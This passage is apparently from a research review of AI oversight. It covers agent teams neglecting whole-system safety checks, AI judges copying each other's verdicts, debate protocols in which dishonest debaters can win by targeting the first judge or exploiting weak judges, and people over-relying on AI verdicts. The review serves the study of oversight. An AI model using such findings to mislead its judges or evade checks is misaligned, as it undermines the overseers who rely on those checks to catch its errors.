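Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Testing accounts for about a quarter of it, and the gap shrinks most when the analysis adds attempts to fix the problem. A lack of checking therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. However, these shares depend on the order in which the analysis adds the behaviours, and agents couldn't try to fix harm they hadn't discovered.

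The 84% figure doesn't prove causation either. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they didn't assign testing or fixing. Agents that were more cautious for some other reason might have both tested more and written programs that treated more patients.

The AI model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result before it started reading. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results suggest that this could bias its judgments. The model had to give a supporting quotation for every behaviour it recorded, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

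A second task supports the explanation less clearly. Agents built a news recommender that was meant to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. Single agents again did better on safety, by 12.4 points, but the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. In teams with the basic arrangement, at least one agent discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, although it had the largest on the sepsis task.

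The problem in these teams was divided responsibility. Each programmer could do her own part well, but no part included checking that the whole program was safe. If nobody had given a verdict on the whole program, there was none to copy, so hiding verdicts wouldn't have helped. The programmers may also have had motives other than free riding. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and that agents who go beyond their assigned work can cause harm.

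More review did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a single agent, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. This was true even though reviewers in each arrangement were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably close the gap either.

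Giving the responsibility to one programmer worked better. The manager named a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams, though the benefit was uneven across models. Most of this gain was associated with more testing and with finding and fixing more problems. The result resembles Cymek's finding that people checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance, but the safety lead also had the authority to act on what it found.

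A written safety specification from the manager raised the score by 15 points without increasing testing, perhaps because it made the programmers more cautious. Teams with both the specification and the lead gained 32 points. On the news task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, and the two together added 8.5. In a third set of tasks, in which agents running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher for ethics than a single agent.

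### Measuring an AI judge's effort

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that compared how many tokens or tool calls an AI judge used when it could see other judges' verdicts and when it couldn't. Kapetanovic and colleagues report how many tokens each type of prompt used, but they don't compare calls that included an earlier score with calls that didn't. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether agents tested a program, but the ordinary teams had no verdict on the whole program to follow.

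The closest evidence is an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, where an AI reviewer looked up fewer facts when the prompt claimed that the drafter made few errors. Seeing another judge's approval might also make an AI check less, but the experiment didn't test that.

To test for free riding directly, an experimenter could give an AI judge cases with known answers and a tool for checking them, such as a search engine or a calculator. The judge would work through each case twice, once with the earlier verdicts hidden and once with them visible, and the experimenter would record every use of the tool. Some of the earlier verdicts would have to be wrong, at a rate stated in the prompt. If the judge used the tool less when the verdicts were visible and also missed more of the earlier judges' mistakes, it would be relying on their checks. If it used the tool just as often but still repeated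 their mistakes, the problem would be how it weighed the evidence.

AI judges may copy each other's verdicts for reasons other than saving effort, since a model has a reason to use fewer tokens only if its training or instructions reward short answers or penalise tool use. An experimenter could test this by penalising the judge for each tool use and seeing whether visible verdicts then reduced its checking more than they did without the penalty.

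The results may also change with newer models. None of these experiments showed other overseers' verdicts to GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Across Hashemi and colleagues' 13 models, those with higher scores on a general ability test herded less, which suggests that newer models might be less swayed by a tally. Srinivasan and colleagues found no such trend in how much safety declined when agents worked in teams, so a model that resists copying could still leave the final check to someone else.

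## Debate judges, and people who check after an AI verdict

A judge who sees a colleague's approval usually doesn't learn the reasons for it. In debate, two AI systems give reasons for opposing answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes before a weaker judge decides. The judge is supposed to leave most of the checking to the debaters, but has to do a small part of it alone.

### How debate divides the work

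Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to look for errors in what the other says. Members of an ordinary panel often lack that reason. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show where this holds.

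Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the other, Bob, disputes it. Alice must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one for her to split again in the same way. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to confirm that each pair of figures adds up and test whether that last number is prime.

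An honest debater's advantage depends on the judge doing that last test. If the judge tosses a coin instead, Alice wins half the time with a false total. If the judge does the test one time in ten and otherwise tosses a coin, an honest debater wins 55% of the time, an advantage so small that a more persuasive liar could overcome it.

Judges can also stop reading too soon. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would confidently choose the wrong destination.

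Debate theory barely addresses whether judges will make the effort to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as a fixed part of the game, not as a player who makes choices. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the effort of oversight by how many times the judge has to consult the transcript, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks. Checking therefore takes little effort, but a judge who sees that colleagues have already decided may still skip it.

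### Several judges of one debate

Researchers have rarely tested debates with more than one judge, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which proposes such debates. It also cites a proof that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a varied jury might reduce. Because so few experiments exist, the effect of visible verdicts on a jury has to be inferred from models of judges who decide in turn.

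If each of nine judges would pick the honest side 80% of the time after reading the debate carefully, the figures from those models also apply here. The dishonest debater wins about 2% of the time when the judges can't see each other's verdicts and err independently, but 20% of the time when only the first judge reads the debate and the rest follow the tally.

A dishonest debater would then do best to aim its arguments at the first judge. Raising its chance of fooling her from 20% to 40% would also double its chance of winning the whole panel. With blinded judges, the same improvement with one judge would raise its chance of winning only from 2.0% to 2.9%.

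Blinding would probably help less than these figures suggest, because all nine judges read the same transcript and the same misleading argument could fool most of them. Giving each judge a separate debate might reduce this problem. Debate could also make copying less harmful if the debaters can add statements after the first verdict, since the losing debater would have an incentive to tell the next judge what the first one overlooked.

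### Whether judges test the arguments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges had limited access to a text, and the debaters quoted passages from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments, human and AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

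But a judge can also rely on the opponent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as claims to verify. In two pairings of models, debate made no difference, and the judges' verification rate fell by tens of percentage points when the transcript included a critic.

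This is close to direct evidence that an AI judge can check less because it can see someone else's assessment. However, the critic was not a fellow judge, and the drop in checking may reflect how those models read a transcript more than any attempt to save effort. In both pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, which may be why relying on it neither lowered nor raised the judges' accuracy.

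In the same experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Weak judges may do better if the advisers settle their disagreement first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than they did with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that a weak judge can verify an agreed chain of steps more easily than it can weigh two sophisticated arguments. But an agreed answer is also easy to accept without verification, and if both advisers share a mistake, neither will point it out.

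### When a few checks make a judge worse

Even a judge that checks can end up less accurate. A small experiment from April 2026 used 106 questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of the AI model Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both had a page-long description of the world. The judge could not see the description, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular claim. That copy replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

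The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except that the 20-query figure comes from only 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in about 6 debates when it relied on the arguments alone and in about 30 when it could make two queries. With 20 queries it made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that would happen about 12% of the time even if its true error rate were still 5.3%. The smaller judge was worse throughout, and some of the differences between its results could be due to chance.

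The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of its new mistakes, the larger judge queried a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the helper wrongly answered no. In one debate, for example, the judge asked whether someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but not whether there had been a dispute, so the helper should have answered "not addressed".

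The smaller judge had a different weakness. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it queried a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the helper confirmed the claim, the judge took this as support for the dishonest debater's whole case.

In the economic models, free evidence can never make a judge less accurate, because she can always ignore it. These judges, however, gave a single reply far more weight than it deserved. When the larger judge had two queries, dishonest debaters won five times as often as when it had none, but a panel that counted checks would have rated its work with two queries higher.

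The length of a model's reasoning can mislead in the same way. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small AI models judge whether other models' answers matched a known solution. The judges either gave a verdict within 10 tokens (roughly words) or could reason for up to 8,192. Of the 13 models that could do both, 8 were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with longer reasoning on general questions. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, longer reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95%. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help when the judge has something to work out, but can reduce accuracy when it only has to compare two numbers.

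### AI judges who debate each other

In some systems, "debate" means that the judges themselves exchange views before giving a final verdict. Laddha and colleagues had three judges reach separate verdicts, then read and criticise each other's for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. In every arrangement tested, the group was less accurate than its best member alone. The smallest loss was 0.69 percentage points, for three copies of the same model. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

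Voting without discussion barely improved accuracy, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Laddha and colleagues think that discussion did worse because a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to examine, so a judge that was right can switch to another's confident wrong verdict. They expect debate to be more useful for open-ended scoring, where judges can point to specific strengths and faults.

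Discussion can also make judges more sensitive to a false majority. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge choose the better of two answers and then discuss its choice with an AI critic for three rounds. They ran each case twice, once with an added statement that most people preferred one of the answers. They measured bandwagon bias by how often the final verdict stayed the same across the two runs, with lower consistency indicating stronger bias.

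The first round of discussion made verdicts less consistent in all nine pairings of judge and critic and on both sets of cases, by about four percentage points on average. When GPT-4o mini debated a copy of itself, for example, consistency on one set fell from 74.6% to 66.7%, then recovered to 70.4% by the third round. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the bias and that more rounds do not reliably reverse this effect.

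However, their measure can't be used to tell whether the judges followed the crowd more, because it counts any change of verdict, including one away from the majority. Consistency also fell in a test with no crowd, in which the judge reasoned about the question before assessing the answers (from 83.5% to 73.1% for GPT-4o mini). The team encouraged the critic to disagree, so the discussion may have made every verdict less stable.

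Ma and colleagues also tested a "meta-judge", a model that reads several judges' separate verdicts and then picks one or writes its own. The judges never saw each other's verdicts, so an early opinion could not spread among them. The meta-judge's consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's.

### Evidence instead of labels

People who check an AI system's answers often see its verdict before they start. Jain and colleagues tested how much of the AI's work to show them. Their assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, labelled a sentence accurate or inaccurate, and stated its confidence. Separate groups of online workers saw different parts of this output.

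The comparison covers the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, of which it labeled only 60.5% correctly. The table shows how often individual workers were right when the assistant was right and when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and label | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
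| The same, plus reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | About the same as with no assistance | About the same as with no assistance |

Workers who saw the label and reasoning followed the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Showing workers only the search results and quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and this was the only form of assistance that did significantly better than none. The quotations may have helped even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

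The short debate prevented over-reliance but did not help workers either, perhaps because they ignored both sides. A label with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, even without reasoning. The label alone made workers more accurate when the assistant was right, and their accuracy did not fall significantly when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues compared workers' accuracy but not their effort, so workers who saw a label may have read less, or read just as much but trusted the label too much. Either way, a worker who sees only evidence has to draw her own conclusion.

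In a follow-up where all workers saw search results and quotations, majorities were more accurate than individuals, judging 84.5% of these sentences correctly compared with 75.1%. Voting would have added little if the shared evidence had led everyone to the same mistakes. The team did not collect enough ratings to find out whether majorities would gain as much when everyone sees the same label.

The benefit of assistance disappeared with practice. Once unassisted workers' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences. Showing the full output, with label and confidence, at that point made workers less accurate than they were alone.

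### Twenty minutes of research

Seeing an AI verdict first influences people even when they check thoroughly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an older AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

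Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but were, on average, no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But failing to find a contradiction in 20 minutes on a specialist question is weak evidence that the answer is right. GPT-4's suggestions did not point them to a contradiction either. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

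Participants did the work, so this was not free riding. But they looked for evidence with an answer already in mind, and an observer who recorded only their hours would have judged the checking excellent. The study did not test a full debate, and its result may not hold for expert judges or easier questions.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people discussed questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw its arguments for both answers. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's own score, so again the protocol did not beat simply accepting the model's answer.

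A team that outperforms both the person and the AI may still not be catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while an AI is right 75% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Alone, she is right 65% of the time. If she answers the questions she knows and otherwise accepts the AI's answer, she is right 82.5% of the time, but she never questions the AI on anything she doesn't know. Once the AI also knows everything she knows, she no longer improves on its accuracy.

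Recchia and colleagues think this strategy explains part of an influential 2022 result in which people and a language model did better together than apart. On factual questions in that study, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6). That fits the strategy, although harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes.

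### Less effort, or badly weighted advice

When people do badly after seeing an AI verdict, they may have gathered less evidence of their own or combined their evidence badly with the verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these two causes in an experiment where people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI verdict was GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, 70% of statements rated at 70% were true.

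In one condition, participants saw only the overall share of true statements, so their answers reflected their own evidence. The economists used these answers to estimate how good people's evidence was at each level of effort. They measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked a search link and whether they reported using an outside source. In another condition, participants also saw the AI's probability. The economists used these participants' effort to estimate what evidence they had found, then compared the participants' answers with the best possible combination of that evidence and the AI's.

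Seeing the AI's probability reduced participants' effort. They spent 44.6 seconds on a statement instead of 48.3, and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They saved the most time, about 7 seconds, when the AI rated a statement more than 75% likely to be true, and only about 1 second when it gave a rating between 25% and 75%.

But the lost effort would have made participants right only 0.1 percentage points less often if they had relied on their own evidence alone. The drop was 2.7 points for the few statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. These estimates assume that the three measures capture all the relevant effort. If participants spent as long on a page but paid less attention, as the people who inspected circuit boards after a robot did, the method would not detect it.

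Misjudging the evidence did more harm. Participants trusted their own findings too much and so followed the AI too little. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points. They gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight, so correcting that would have added only 0.1 points. Jain and colleagues' workers, by contrast, followed the AI too much. Among other differences between the two experiments, Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability without reasons and told participants the right answer after each statement, which overseers seldom learn so quickly.

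The estimates favour letting the AI decide alone when it gives a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%, and leaving the other cases to people, who are shown the AI's probability. When Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy, it was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Hiding the probability from people made almost no difference (74.7%), because it carried little information in the cases where the AI was uncertain.

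The AI's verdict is much more useful to people when they have to make every decision. They were right 72.3% of the time when they saw its probability and 68.9% when they didn't, so the benefit of the information far outweighed the loss from reduced effort. They did just as well (72.5%) with a simpler display that had only three possible probabilities, like a traffic light.

People add less accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates of how people respond to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures may overstate how much people help, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes by Sol that the economists examined were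 on statements with a wrong or ambiguous official answer.
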